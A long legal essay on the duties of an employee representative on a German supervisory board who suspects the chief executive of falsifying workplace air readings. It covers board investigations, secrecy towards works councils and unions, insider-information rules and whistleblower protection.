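The court then set out two steps for a supervisory board dealing with a possible claim. First, the board must establish what happened, whether the manager is liable, and whether a lawsuit would be likely to recover the money. It does not need to be certain of winning. The board must allow for the wide freedom that managers need in business, where taking risks and making mistakes are part of the job. A manager with poor business instincts may deserve to be replaced without owing anyone damages. Managers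 are liable when they clearly overstep the limits of responsible, well-informed decision-making, or breach a duty in some other way.

Second, if the claim is likely to succeed, the board must normally pursue it. It may refrain only if important company interests against pursuing the claim weigh at least about as much as the reasons for doing so. Damage to business or reputation can count, as can disruption to the management board's work. Sympathy for a manager with a good record can count only in exceptional cases, for instance where the breach and the loss are minor but a claim would have drastic consequences for him.

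The appeal court had wanted to leave supervisory boards much more freedom, and would have found a duty to act only in extreme cases, such as a threat to the company's survival. It feared that close judicial review would turn the boards' work into a legal exercise. This concern has some merit, since directors who expect a court to second-guess them may sue managers merely to protect themselves. But the Federal Court of Justice reasoned convincingly that business discretion belongs to the people who run the business, whereas deciding whether a manager owes the company money is a judgement about facts and law that anybody with a possible claim has to make. The court also noted that giving up a promising claim comes very close to waiving it. Under the Act, a waiver requires a three-year wait and the approval of the shareholders' meeting, and a minority holding a tenth of the share capital can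 block it.

The judgment did not settle whether ARAG's chief executive was liable. The court sent the case back because nobody had yet established the facts.

The main difficulty for the ten shareholder members who refuse an investigation is the order of the two steps. They may well argue that suing the chief executive would publicize the falsified readings and drive customers away, and the court accepted that such reasons can matter. But they can rely on those reasons only after finding out what happened. The court did not say how strong a suspicion must be before the duty to investigate begins, but a statement by the head of internal audit that the chief executive had figures altered is hard to dismiss as gossip.

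The judgment helps less with dismissal, because the court counted appointing and dismissing managers among the tasks where a supervisory board does have business discretion. The judgment also concerned damages, so it applies to the fume readings only if the deception has caused the company a loss or may still cause one, for instance through compensation to employees who fell ill.

### When silence becomes a breach

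Leaving all this to more experienced members would be risky for the technician, as the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil II ZR 78/24* (2025) shows. The judgment concerns the inattentive chair of a small insurance brokerage's three-member supervisory board, who had also founded the company. The other two members had resigned by the autumn of 2012, and the company did no business in 2013 and 2014. The chair's oversight consisted of asking the manager, when they met by chance in the street or at the local baker's, whether everything was all right.

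In April 2015 the manager began buying land at foreclosure auctions and reselling it, which the company's articles did not allow. One customer paid for two properties but never became their owner. The company could not fully repay him, so he took over its claim against the chair and sued for about €143,000. The lower courts dismissed his case, reasoning that a dormant company needed only a yearly check, which would have come too late to prevent the sales.

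The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision. Managers must report every quarter even if nothing is happening, and the supervisory board must insist on proper reports if it doesn't receive them. This duty falls on each member as well as on the board. It continued even though the chair was the only member left and could not pass a resolution. If reports seem unclear, incomplete or wrong, the board must ask questions and, where necessary, make its own inquiries. Once it learns that a manager is acting unlawfully, it must step in. The chair had breached his duty, but he may still escape liability because the court sent the case back for further findings.

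The judgment makes passivity dangerous for ordinary members too. A member has to prove that they met their duty or were not at fault. The company has to show that the breach caused the loss, but the court presumes that the company's other officers would have behaved properly. A worker director who kept quiet would therefore have to give specific reasons for thinking that the shareholder side would have outvoted her anyway. She also could not reduce her liability to the company by showing that the manager was much more to blame, because each of them owes the company the full amount and they settle their shares afterwards. The shareholders' meeting does not cancel the claim by voting to approve the board's work.

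The technician has heard about the readings, whereas the chair didn't know about the land deals, so in that respect her position is worse than his. Her duty of secrecy gives her no reason to withhold what she heard from the board, and her duties of care and loyalty require her to raise it.

It is less clear how far she must go. If she demands a report, calls for a meeting and votes for an investigation, she has used the main powers the Act gives her. In ARAG/Garmenbeck, the court mentioned the argument that members can guard against liability by having their votes recorded, but did not decide whether this is enough. A recorded vote would probably help her little if she had never asked for the information needed to vote sensibly. The court also said that a member may sue over an unlawful resolution, but did not say that an outvoted member must.

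### Where the internal route fails

All these powers work best when the chair is honest but cautious. A chair who is helping the chief executive can do a lot of damage without breaking any voting rule. Managers report unexpected important events to the chair first, and the chair need not inform the other members until the next meeting. The chair could also show the chief executive the technician's request for a meeting. This would be a breach if secrecy applies towards a suspected manager, but the technician might discover it only after the data had gone. Writing to all members at once makes the request less likely to disappear, but does not reduce the risk of a leak.

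If the chair and the chief executive covered up the readings together, each would also have a say in whether the company pursued the other. This is because the supervisory board brings claims against managers, and the management board brings claims against members of the supervisory board.

Worker directors can also be shut out if the supervisory board gives the inquiry to a committee, because board members who don't belong to it may attend its meetings unless the chair decides otherwise. The shareholder side might even set up a committee with no worker directors. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that excluding them on principle from a personnel committee with power to take decisions was abusive discrimination, unless there were substantial reasons in the particular case. Köstler reports that in three earlier disputes the companies gave way after somebody sued, and that lower courts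 later applied the 1993 ruling to boards where employees held only a third of the seats.

A company could still argue that the ruling covered committees that take decisions, while its own committee only prepares them. It could also claim that the technician is too close to the affected plant, which might justify leaving her out but would hardly justify leaving out the other seven worker directors.

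Committee papers are not secret from the rest of the board. Köstler stresses that committee members may talk freely to their colleagues and the committee must report regularly to the full board. One regional court also recognised other members' right to demand information from a committee. A committee that wants to reveal little can still offer a short summary of results, though Köstler insists that the summary must convey the essentials. The full board can also decide not to send out copies of the managers' written reports. It cannot stop members from reading them, but a laboratory technician who has an hour with a thick technical file and cannot take it home will struggle to spot what is missing.

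The last possibility is that all members get the papers, discuss them and vote to close the matter. Those who voted to close it may have been protecting themselves, since a thorough inquiry could reveal that they overlooked earlier warnings and share liability for the loss. The worker directors can challenge the resolution in court, but a judgment that the refusal was void does not itself appoint an investigator. Litigation is also slow. ARAG's supervisory board first refused to act in June 1992, and nearly five years later the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back for basic findings of fact. If the company was listed when the breach occurred, its claim against a manager lasts ten years, so a later board may still recover the money, but employees will have gone on breathing the fumes in the meantime.

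The shareholders' meeting can also order the company to sue, as ARAG's did in October 1994. But the supervisory board needs another majority vote to call such a meeting, and the shareholders have to know that there are grounds to sue. Shareholders belong to neither board, so the duty of secrecy also covers disclosures to them.

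## Telling the works council, the workforce, a union or an adviser

If the board refuses to act, or the technician wants help before she confronts it, she will probably think first of her fellow works councillors, her colleagues at the plant and her union. She must keep the company's secrets from all of them. The clearest exception in German law is for an adviser she chooses with care.

### A release that works in one direction

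Works councillors may tell the technician secrets of a kind that she may not tell them. Under section 79 of the Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, they must not divulge or use trade or business secrets that they learned as councillors and that the employer expressly called confidential. The section lifts this duty among the councillors themselves and towards several other people, including worker directors. It places the same duty on union representatives and on the economic committee, which management must inform about the company's finances and plans. The releases do not match up neatly:

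| Who knows the secret | Who would like to hear it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Works councillor | Worker director | May tell |
| Economic committee member | Works councillor or worker director | May tell |
| Works councillor | Economic committee member | The wording of section 79 contains no release |
| Worker director | Works councillor | No statute contains a release |

Most German legal writers infer from the last row that worker directors must keep secrets from the works council just as they would from any outsider. They argue that Parliament let works councillors share secrets with worker directors and could have allowed the reverse if it had wanted to. They also point out that Parliament let people hold both offices, and conclude that anyone who does must resolve the conflict by staying loyal to the company and keeping its secrets. They add that informing the council is management's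 job, which a single director should not take over.

Köstler disagrees. He finds nothing in the history of the co-determination laws to show that Parliament deliberately withheld a release. Management must tell the council a great deal anyway, and councillors have their own duty to keep business secrets, so in his view the company often loses little if a worker director speaks first. In the 1930 dismissal case, before it reached the Reich Labour Court, the Regional Labour Court in Mannheim similarly said that anyone judging a worker director's report to the council should remember that the employer had to give the councillors information anyway.

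Köstler also relies on freedom of expression. A statute may limit that freedom, but the Federal Constitutional Court's case law requires judges to interpret the statute in the light of the freedom it restricts. He concludes that judges may not read the secrecy duty so broadly that a worker director can no longer say anything. But he considers it too crude to claim that secrecy plays no role between worker directors and works councils, and he concedes that information may not stay secret when many people receive it, even if they are asked to keep it to themselves. Larger workplaces have larger works councils, with nine members for a plant of 400 voters and 35 for a site with 8,000 employees.

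His argument works best for business plans, such as a plant closure, which management will eventually have to discuss with the council. It is weaker for a suspicion about the chief executive. Section 79 covers only trade and business secrets, whereas a board member must also protect other confidential information. The employer has also not told the council to keep this suspicion secret. Köstler advises worker directors to point out the need for secrecy when they report to the council, but section 79 refers to a statement by the employer, and it is doubtful whether a worker director's warning would count. A councillor who repeated the technician's story might therefore breach no duty under section 79, even though the worker director had breached her own duty by telling the council.

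### The takeover case

The leading decisions on this question came from a single incident. A worker director who also belonged to the works council told the council about an upcoming company takeover. The director had learned of it on the supervisory board, which had been expressly told that the matter was confidential. Julia Cuntz, a lawyer at the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and Sebastian Sick of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung described the incident in a 2010 article that Köstler's guide reprints.

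On 7 November 2006 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart removed the director from the supervisory board. It said that members may not decide for themselves which information is confidential. Köstler accepts that a member's own assessment is not final, but he rejects the court's reasoning for the removal because it relied on the view of secrecy that he considers too broad.

The company also wanted to dismiss the director from their job. An employer that wants to dismiss a works councillor without notice needs the council's consent, or a labour court order in its place. The Federal Labour Court decided against the dismissal on 23 October 2008 (2 ABR 59/07). It considered dismissal without notice disproportionate because the director had already lost the board seat and could not repeat the breach. The court was inclined to think that such a breach could justify dismissal, but left the question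 open.

The decision is better known for holding that, in principle, a worker director's duty of secrecy applies towards the works council too, even if the director is a member of it. The court left open whether there is an exception when the employer seriously violates its own duties to inform the council.

Köstler objects that the court did not need to settle the secrecy question, since the dismissal would have failed anyway. He also criticises it for ignoring the Bayer judgment, which allows discussion in a closed circle outside the board. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave room for a better-argued case, but a worker director who brought one would risk their seat and perhaps their job. Leuchters and Gieseke, writing for the same foundation thirteen years after Köstler, no longer contest the rule. They tell worker directors not to discuss confidential matters with works councillors,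 even though the councillors have their own duty of secrecy.

The exception that the Federal Labour Court left open could matter to the technician. Many writers who otherwise support strict secrecy accept that a worker director may inform the council as a last resort if management withholds what the law requires it to provide. The Works Constitution Act requires employers to give the council comprehensive information in good time, and it makes the council responsible for seeing that the employer follows safety rules. If the chief executive gave the council the same altered readings that went to the regulator, he misled it about the air that employees breathe, which is worse than withholding information.

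Few cases would fit the exception better. Even so, the technician would first have to ask the supervisory board to make the managers correct the figures, which is the ordinary route. She would then be relying on an exception that the court expressly declined to confirm. The exception would also cover only the true readings, because those are what management owed the council. She would still have to keep confidential how the board members reacted and what they think should happen to the chief executive.

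### Questions the council can ask for itself

The works council may be able to get the readings without the technician disclosing anything. It can ask at any time for the documents it needs for its work. The employer must consult it on all inspections and issues concerning workplace safety, health and environmental protection, and must give it the minutes of inspections in which it has a right to take part. A council that routinely compares exposure records might notice a suspicious year on its own.

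Information can also reach the works council through the economic committee. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must have one. It has three to seven members, including at least one from the works council. Management must inform the committee in full and in good time about the company's economic affairs, which include production methods, plant closures, workplace environmental policy and anything else that may materially affect employees' interests. The committee then reports to the works council. Management may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger trade or business secrets, but a conciliation committee can review that decision.

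Leuchters and Gieseke recommend that at least one worker director sit on the economic committee and ask questions that bring out information the works council needs. The questions must be open, so that nobody can infer a secret from them. If the technician sat on the committee, she could not ask "Who changed the solvent-fume readings before they went to the regulator?", because that would reveal that someone had changed them. She could ask management to present the past two years' air measurements from every plant, explain how the company checks them, and provide the original instrument records, since anyone interested in workplace safety could ask for the same things.

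Leuchters and Gieseke suggest an order for the meetings: the works council first, then the worker directors' preparatory meeting, the supervisory board and finally the economic committee, which can report back to the council. The technician's council meets in two days, so it may meet before the committee has had a chance to ask any questions. She can still listen at that meeting. If another councillor has heard complaints about the air at the plant, they can tell her everything they know, and she can support a request for the records without adding anything she learned on the board.

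A company might object that a director who asks a question only to get a board secret to the council is evading the duty of secrecy. But management still decides what to answer, and the committee had a right to the information all along. The method would be harder to defend if the technician explained to colleagues why they should ask.

The bigger weakness is that the managers supply the answers. A chief executive who falsified figures for a regulator may well give the same figures to seven employees. The original instrument records are therefore the most useful thing to request, although asking for them might alert him, as a report to the supervisory board might. Köstler recommends that economic committees reuse a standard set of questions. If this committee already asked for measurement data every quarter, one more request would attract much less attention than a sudden question about solvent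 fumes a week after the board meeting.

This route may reveal that the readings were false without showing who ordered the change. Cuntz and Sick argue that an economic committee should discuss almost everything a supervisory board discusses, except personnel matters, long-term strategic decisions and preliminary negotiations over purchases and sales. Whether the chief executive should keep his job is a personnel matter for the supervisory board.

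Read literally, section 79 does not release the works council from secrecy towards the economic committee. A council that already knows a business secret would therefore have to hide it when asking the committee to look into the subject. Köstler finds this rule hard to understand, since the committee exists to gather information for the council. The council can avoid the problem by giving the economic committee's tasks to one of its own committees.

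### Reports to the workforce

Unlike telling a works council, telling the whole workforce means the information is no longer secret. Even Köstler, who wants more openness towards councils, says that worker directors should not aim to share company secrets with the staff. Supporters of strict secrecy add that employees elect representatives to help oversee a business and have no claim to follow every discussion themselves.

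However, worker directors may report on their work. In the Bayer judgment, the court found no basis for a general ban on revealing the subject, course and result of board discussions. The works council can invite worker directors, including those who do not work at the site, to speak at a staff meeting, and many companies regularly put a report from the supervisory board on the agenda. Leuchters and Gieseke link this reporting to employees' right to recall their representatives, which employees can hardly use sensibly without knowing what those representatives do.

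Worker directors can also report in writing. When worker directors from IG Metall distributed leaflets at Volkswagen, several legal opinions were prepared to support an attempt to stop them. One of the lawyers consulted in 1980, the judge who had presided over the Bayer case and later became president of the Federal Court of Justice, saw no objection as long as the leaflets did not publish company secrets. Cuntz and Sick would allow general information about a meeting's subject and outcome, but advise directors never to pass on board papers and to leave out personnel matters, details of the discussion and other members' positions.

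Under these limits, she can still report much of an ordinary meeting. The technician could tell colleagues that the board had discussed last year's results and an investment programme that the company had already announced, and that she had argued for more spending on ventilation. In the present case she can say very little. If she announced that she had called for an urgent investigation at the plant, she would reveal what she was supposed to keep secret. Promising that she was "looking into the air problem" would also reveal the problem to anyone who did not know about it.

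This is hard to accept when 400 people are breathing the fumes. On the pluralist reading, a serious, immediate danger to them would weigh heavily against secrecy. But a staff meeting is a poor way to deal with the danger if the technician doesn't know the true readings or what protection people need. Her first request to the supervisory board should therefore be for new measurements, with better ventilation or breathing protection in the meantime. The company can order these within hours and tell the workers why, without first deciding whether the chief executive is to blame.

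### What a Danish worker director told his union

A union official is an outsider too, even if the union nominated some of the worker directors. If the company's securities trade on a stock exchange, telling the union can also break the law on inside information, which is precise, unpublished information that would likely move their price noticeably. This law is meant to protect investors, so it can apply even where company law would allow a director to speak.

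The best-known case involving a worker director began in Copenhagen in August 2000. The facts come from *Grongaard & Bang* (2005), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities on the EU's 1989 insider-dealing directive. Knud Grøngaard was a staff-elected member of the board of RealDanmark, a listed financial company with almost 7,000 employees. He also led a section of Finansforbundet, the finance workers' union, as its secretary, and represented the union on a committee it had set up with the company.

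On 23 August, after an extraordinary board meeting, Grøngaard told Allan Bang, the union's general secretary, that RealDanmark planned to enter merger negotiations with Danske Bank. Over the following days Bang consulted his two deputies and Christensen, a colleague in the union's secretariat. On 31 August Christensen bought RealDanmark shares for about €48,000.

Grøngaard spoke to Bang again on 26 September because he wanted to help the staff deal with the consequences of the merger. They discussed the timetable and the expected rise in the share price, which they understood to be between 60% and 70%. Bang then gave some of this information to the head of the secretariat and to Christensen, who bought about €214,000 more in shares. The companies announced the merger on 2 October and the price rose by about 65%. Christensen sold at once, made about €180,000, and later received a six-month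 prison sentence.

Grøngaard had not traded or advised anyone else to trade. Prosecutors charged him and Bang with unlawful disclosure, punishable under Danish law by a fine or up to 18 months in prison. Both the directive and the Danish statute permitted disclosure in the normal course of a person's employment, profession or duties. The Copenhagen court asked the EU court whether that exception covered a worker director who confides in his union.

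The EU court answered that it could, but only under narrow conditions. The disclosure had to be closely linked to the director's duties, strictly necessary for performing them, and proportionate. National courts had to consider how sensitive the information was, and the judges noted that news of a merger between listed companies is generally very sensitive. The courts also had to consider that each additional person who knows increases the risk of misuse. Bang's conversations with his colleagues therefore needed their own justification, even if Grøngaard had been right to speak to Bang.

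EU legislation did not settle what a worker director's duties were, so the court left it largely to national law to determine whether consulting a union was a normal part of them. Even where national law allowed the conversation, the disclosure still had to be strictly necessary.

Back in Denmark, two courts found Grøngaard guilty and fined him 5,000 kroner, or about €670. The Supreme Court acquitted him on 14 May 2009. According to *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), a briefing by the Danish law firm Gorrissen Federspiel, the court found that a worker director can generally discuss a merger with the head of the employees' union if the merger is significant for the employees. It gave weight to the conversation's purpose, which was to work out what position to take on the merger. The deal affected 20,000 of the union's 50,000 members and would eliminate up to 3,500 jobs.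 The court even considered it reasonably justifiable to reveal the exchange ratio between the two companies' shares.

That last point is hard to reconcile with strict necessity, because a union can discuss redundancies without knowing how many Danske Bank shares a RealDanmark shareholder will receive. A defender of the acquittal could argue that the exchange ratio helps to show whether shareholders will accept the deal, and so whether the union should prepare for it, but that makes the ratio useful without clearly making it indispensable. Cuntz and Sick welcome the Danish result as pragmatic and consider the EU court's test too narrow, but following that test is safer for a director who wants to stay out of court.

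The law firm Gorrissen Federspiel reads the acquittal as allowing worker directors to tell their union about an issue only if it is of significant importance to employees and telling the union improves the director's ability to look after employees' interests. The firm assumes that the same reasoning limits the ordinary duty of secrecy under Danish company law, although the Supreme Court ruled only on the securities statute. It stresses that the judgment does not allow worker directors to consult their unions about everything.

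A German court could well be stricter. The EU court's ruling depended largely on how national law defines a worker director's role, and the Federal Labour Court decided in 2008 that this role does not ordinarily include sharing secrets with the works council. It would be odd for a German court to allow disclosure to a union's head office more readily than to a body of employees inside the company.

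### Hints and mistaken suspicions

The rule at issue in Grøngaard's case is now in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied directly in every member state since July 2016. Article 10 forbids anyone who holds inside information to disclose it to another person, except in the normal exercise of an employment, profession or duties. The wording has hardly changed, so the 2005 test remains the natural starting point for a worker director.

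In case C-363/24, decided in 2026, the EU's Court of Justice considered how little a person has to reveal for it to count as inside information. The Swedish bank Carnegie held shares in the games company Starbreeze as security for a loan to a company owned by Starbreeze's chief executive and main shareholder. On 15 November 2018, after the shares had fallen, Carnegie began to sell them. Starbreeze's head of communications then emailed the bank to say that the chief executive was on the company's insider list, a register of people with access to inside information, and could not sell after 13:33. The email gave no reason. The chief executive had learned that the finance chief was resigning.

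According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the court regarded merely being on an insider list as neutral in principle. But adding that the chief executive could not sell implied that he knew something bad about the company, and his position made the hint more significant. An investor could use that hint without knowing what had happened, so the message could be inside information.

The email was also slightly wrong, since Starbreeze entered his name on the list a few minutes after sending it, but this did not matter. Information that later proves incorrect can still qualify if it was credible when the person disclosed it and could give the recipient an advantage over other investors. Information fails the precision test only if it is too vague or general to allow any conclusion about its effect on the price.

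The case concerned a bank, Carnegie, accused of insider dealing, and the Swedish courts still had to consider whether it had a defence. The court did not rule on what directors may tell a union. But the same definition of inside information applies when a director talks to a union, and it affects two excuses that a worker director might otherwise rely on.

One is that she only gave a hint. If the technician's company is listed and she tells a union official that the board will meet on Sunday without the chief executive, that remark from a board member suggests that his position is in danger, even though she has not mentioned the readings. Advising the official not to buy the company's shares for a while would be just as revealing. "I can't talk about the board this week" is probably too vague, but it would mean more to an official who knew that the two of them had planned to discuss the chief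 executive.

The other excuse is that she had only a suspicion, which later turned out to be unfounded. The head of internal audit is a reliable source on such a matter, so her account would be credible even if the chief executive eventually proved that he had corrected a faulty instrument. It is less certain whether the information would also be likely to affect the share price. A modest fine and new ventilation at one plant might hardly matter to a company with 12,000 employees, but the sudden dismissal of its chief executive for deceiving a regulator could matter a good deal.

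### From a merger to misconduct

Neither the EU court nor the Danish Supreme Court considered what a worker director may tell a union about wrongdoing by a chief executive. The two Danish conditions suggest that what the director may say would depend on the kind of wrongdoing.

The fume readings easily meet the first condition. A threat to health is at least as important to the people affected as the loss of a job, and protecting members from dangerous working conditions is one of a union's main tasks. It would be strange if Grøngaard could discuss the exchange ratio of a merger but the technician could not ask her union's occupational health specialist about the fumes. Fewer people are affected, 400 instead of 20,000, but they face a more serious harm.

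The second condition is harder to meet. Grøngaard needed to decide what position to take on a business plan that would reshape the workforce, and his union would probably have to negotiate its effects. The technician already knows that the company must establish the true readings and stop the exposure, but she needs help getting the board to do this and interpreting the measurements. She can get that help from a lawyer and a technical expert without informing the union's leadership.

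Any claim of necessity would also be weaker on a German board like the technician's than on RealDanmark's, because two of the eight worker directors on her board are union representatives. She may speak freely to them, and they will often have the experience that she would otherwise seek at the union's head office. If she has not spoken to them first, it would be difficult to argue that telling the general secretary was strictly necessary.

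The case for telling the union is weaker still if the chief executive stole from the company. The theft might eventually threaten jobs, but so might almost any serious business problem, and allowing disclosure on that ground would make the exception very wide. The union has no special role in recovering the money. It may also be about to negotiate pay with the chief executive, and the information would then give it leverage over him that has nothing to do with the director's duties.

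One argument for more freedom to disclose information is that a worker director who faces a hostile chair, experienced company lawyers and a divided bench may need an organisation behind her, and that advice from someone who has never sat on a supervisory board may be of little use. The Danish court was prepared to recognise these practical needs. On this view, the union's support helps make employee representation effective, particularly when company leaders have reason to protect themselves.

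This argument justifies a limited conversation better than a full report. The technician could ask a union specialist what a board member should do if a plant's exposure data seem unreliable, without naming the plant or mentioning the chief executive. If the specialist needed the actual measurements, the technician could provide them without saying who altered them. Even this may identify the company, because the specialist knows where she works. She should therefore treat the conversation as a confidential consultation with one named person, who agrees in advance not to involve colleagues. In the Danish affair, the man who traded on the news heard it from the general secretary, not from Grøngaard.

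### Choosing an adviser

The law is more favourable to consulting advisers. In the Bayer judgment, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a member may need expert advice from outside the board before an important decision in order to do the job properly. The member must choose the adviser in a way that prevents leaks and misuse. The same court held in its 1982 Hertie judgment that every member must have, or acquire after election, the minimum knowledge the office requires. An adviser can therefore help the technician understand a difficult question, but cannot do her job for her.

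Köstler considers it practically undisputed that members may consult people with a statutory duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers and auditors. Legal writers disagree about everybody else. Köstler would allow other experts, including those from unions and organisations close to them, if the member binds them to secrecy by express contract until it is clear which information is secret. He cites in support the German Corporate Governance Code of the time, under which board members were to ensure that any staff they involved kept information equally confidential. Leuchters and Gieseke also hold members responsible for securing the silence of any expert or union official they consult, but say that lawyers and others with a statutory duty of secrecy do not usually need a separate agreement.

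So a director may be allowed to tell a union official something in one conversation but not in another, depending on the purpose of the conversation and the safeguards around it. A health specialist who has signed an undertaking and is helping the technician interpret measurements is an adviser, but a regional organiser who hears the story informally and might use it in the next pay dispute is not. Calling someone an adviser afterwards will not help the director if there was no question for that person to answer.

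The law on inside information leads to similar advice. Cuntz and Sick report that, in the view of BaFin, the German financial regulator, a person may pass inside information to outside advisers such as lawyers and auditors if the advisers actually need it for their task. A lawyer advising the technician on her duties would need to know about the audit head's remark, the chair's reaction and the chief executive's alleged part in the deception. An engineer checking whether the instruments could have produced such readings by mistake would need the data but no information about the chief executive.

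The sensible first step for the technician is to call a specialist in employment or company law who does not work for the company. The company's own legal department normally answers to the management board, so it is the wrong place to ask about the person who leads that board. An outside firm may also have the company as a client. She can check this by giving the firm only the names of the company and the people involved. The lawyer can help her decide what is secret, draft her request for a board meeting and judge whether the works council exception is worth the risk.

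She should record whom she consulted, when and why, and what each person received. If an adviser leaks the information despite these precautions, Köstler would apply the general civil-law rules on liability for helpers. Under these rules, the director can avoid paying for the damage by showing that she chose and, where necessary, supervised the adviser with proper care.

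## Reporting to an authority or going to the press

A lawyer can tell the technician what the law requires of her, but only an authority can force the company to explain the altered readings. German law long gave worker directors little protection if they reported to an authority. A European directive of 2019 and a German statute of 2023 strengthened that protection for reports of most breaches of the law. Both largely exclude conduct that is dangerous but legal.

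### The Frankfurt case

In the 1980s, two worker directors contacted the Federal Cartel Office, which enforces German competition law, about their company's activities. They did not tell the rest of the supervisory board. The dispute reached the Regional Court in Frankfurt, whose decision appeared in a legal journal in 1987.

Köstler discusses the decision among cases in which a company asks a court to remove a board member for serious cause. The Frankfurt court reasoned that supervisory board members must cooperate in mutual trust. On that reasoning, the two directors were at fault mainly for informing the Cartel Office without telling their colleagues, regardless of what the office did with the information. Köstler does not report whether they lost their seats. He warns against the court's mutual-trust formula and argues that judges should not make removal easier.

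He distrusts the formula because it is vague and because companies have often tried to interpret it broadly in their own favour. The law is designed to put people with opposing interests on one board. If worker directors had to keep the majority's trust, the majority could treat any unwelcome step as disloyal. Still, the court's view has some merit, because colleagues who hear of a suspicion can correct it or act on it, and telling them usually has little downside.

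The decision is hard to apply to other cases without knowing what the directors reported, and Köstler mentions only "company activities". If the company had joined a price-fixing cartel, it would have had little legitimate interest in hiding that. But if the directors were fighting a lawful merger after losing a vote, they were using a public authority to continue a boardroom dispute.

Other employees also had to be careful. Martin Franzen, a professor of labour law, explains in Giesen, Junker and Rieble's *Die Umsetzung der Whistleblowing-Richtlinie durch das Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (2023), a conference volume, that under German law people were generally expected to report internally first. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), the bill behind the present law, acknowledges that the courts' criteria were vague and left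 anyone who went to an outside body at considerable risk.

### Who and what the new law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law. It expressly covers members of a company's supervisory body. Germany missed the December 2021 deadline to comply. In February 2023 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, refused consent to a first version of the German law, mainly because of the expected cost to business. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), came into force on 2 July 2023.

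The German Act protects anyone who learns of a breach in connection with their occupation, but it does not mention board members. This wording easily covers the technician, who is an employee as well as a director. A union official on the same board does not work for the company, and the company might argue that a board seat is an office rather than an occupation.

That argument should fail, because German courts must interpret the Act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. This duty extends only to the breaches of EU law that the Directive covers. But it would be odd to read the same sentence as protecting a director who reports an unsafe product and not one who reports a theft.

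The Act covers many more breaches than the Directive:

| What the director wants to report | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A crime | Yes |
| A breach punishable by a fine | If the rule protects life, health, or the rights of employees or their representative bodies |
| A breach of rules in a listed field, such as product safety, environmental protection, competition or shareholders' rights | Yes, whatever the penalty |
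| Conduct that looks lawful but defeats the purpose of a covered rule | It can |
| A breach of the company's own compliance rules | No |
| Conduct that is merely unethical | No |

According to the law firm Covington's guide *German Whistleblower Protection Act* (2024), the Act does not cover breaches of company rules or of Germany's anti-discrimination statute. Franzen notes that it also excludes purely unethical conduct.

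The altered fume readings probably qualify on several grounds. Deceiving a regulator may be a crime, rules on exposure to solvents protect health, and environmental protection is one of the listed fields. The Act also covers attempts to conceal a breach, so the technician could report the alteration even if she did not know the true readings.

When she reports, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Act covers the breach, but she does not need proof. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the 1974 ruling recorded by the OGH, which required an accurate and complete account. Franzen adds that a slightly careless mistake about the law does not count against her. A remark by the head of internal audit, who is well placed to know, is probably enough, but a canteen rumour would not be.

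A worker director's motives for reporting do not matter. Franzen contrasts this with the earlier case law of the Federal Labour Court and the European Court of Human Rights, which took motives into account. The law therefore protects a worker director whose report meets its conditions, even if she is in a pay dispute with the chief executive and would be glad to see him go.

### What happens to the duty of secrecy

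Section 6 of the Act allows a person to give a trade secret to a competent reporting office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to uncover a breach. The same rule applies to information protected by a contract or by a federal secrecy law, such as sections 93 and 116 of the Stock Corporation Act. On that condition, the technician may therefore tell a reporting office what she must keep secret in the works council, and section 35 frees her from liability for what she passes on.

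Reporting secrets to the office does not make them public. Its staff must follow the same secrecy rules from the moment they receive the information, and the office may use or pass on secrets only as far as it needs to to follow up the report.

The requirement of necessity limits what the technician may send. The office needs to know what the head of internal audit said and which plant and year it concerned. It may also need to know that the chair moved on to the next item, because this helps it judge whether the company is likely to investigate itself. It does not need the production recipes in the same folder, or another director's opinion of the chief executive's salary.

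The Act does not apply to the information listed in Section 5, which covers national security, the intelligence services, most classified documents, the deliberations of judges, and information that lawyers, doctors and certain other professionals must keep secret. The list does not include a supervisory board's deliberations. This seems unlikely to be an oversight, since Parliament did include those of judges.

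Because of the exclusion for lawyers, the lawyer whom the technician consults cannot report the chief executive on his own initiative. It is less clear whether the technician could report the contents of a memo that a law firm wrote for the supervisory board. The lawyer's duty of secrecy does not bind her, but the Directive leaves legal professional privilege untouched, so the company might claim that the memo is still protected. She can usually avoid the problem by reporting the facts without the memo.

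The security exclusion could cause more trouble for a worker director at an arms manufacturer or an electricity grid operator, because it covers military matters and critical infrastructure. In *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, Gerdemann (2023) pointed out that the bill did not define national security and recommended adding examples. The Act does not define the term either, though it names those two areas.

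The Trade Secrets Act of 2019 has a separate exception for disclosures that uncover an unlawful act or "professional or other misconduct", if they are suited to protecting the general public interest. This exception is wider in that it does not require a report to a particular office, and "other misconduct" can include conduct that breaks no law.

However, the exception lifts only the prohibitions in the Trade Secrets Act, not the wider duty of secrecy under the Stock Corporation Act. A sympathetic court might use it as a guide when deciding whether the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy, but the statute does not require this.

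### Where the report has to go

The technician can choose between an internal reporting office, which companies with 50 or more employees must have, and an external one. Under section 7, people should prefer the internal office if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting does not fear retaliation. This is a recommendation, and neither condition fits a case where the suspect runs the company.

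The main external reporting office is at the Federal Office of Justice, while the Cartel Office and BaFin have offices for their own fields. The two Frankfurt directors would be in a much better position today, because the Act covers breaches of competition law and they could write directly to the Cartel Office if they reasonably suspected one. The Act would not help them if they merely disliked a lawful merger.

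The technician could easily make a mistake by going to the regulator that received the false readings, because a regulator is not automatically a reporting office under the Act. Franzen says that a complaint to prosecutors or another authority does not count as an external report unless that body forwards it to the Federal Office of Justice. A director who went straight to the police might have to rely on the older case law.

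A worker director who speaks up at a board meeting has not made a report under the Act, which defines reports as messages to the designated offices. She may therefore lack the Act's protection if the chief executive retaliates against her for what she told the board.

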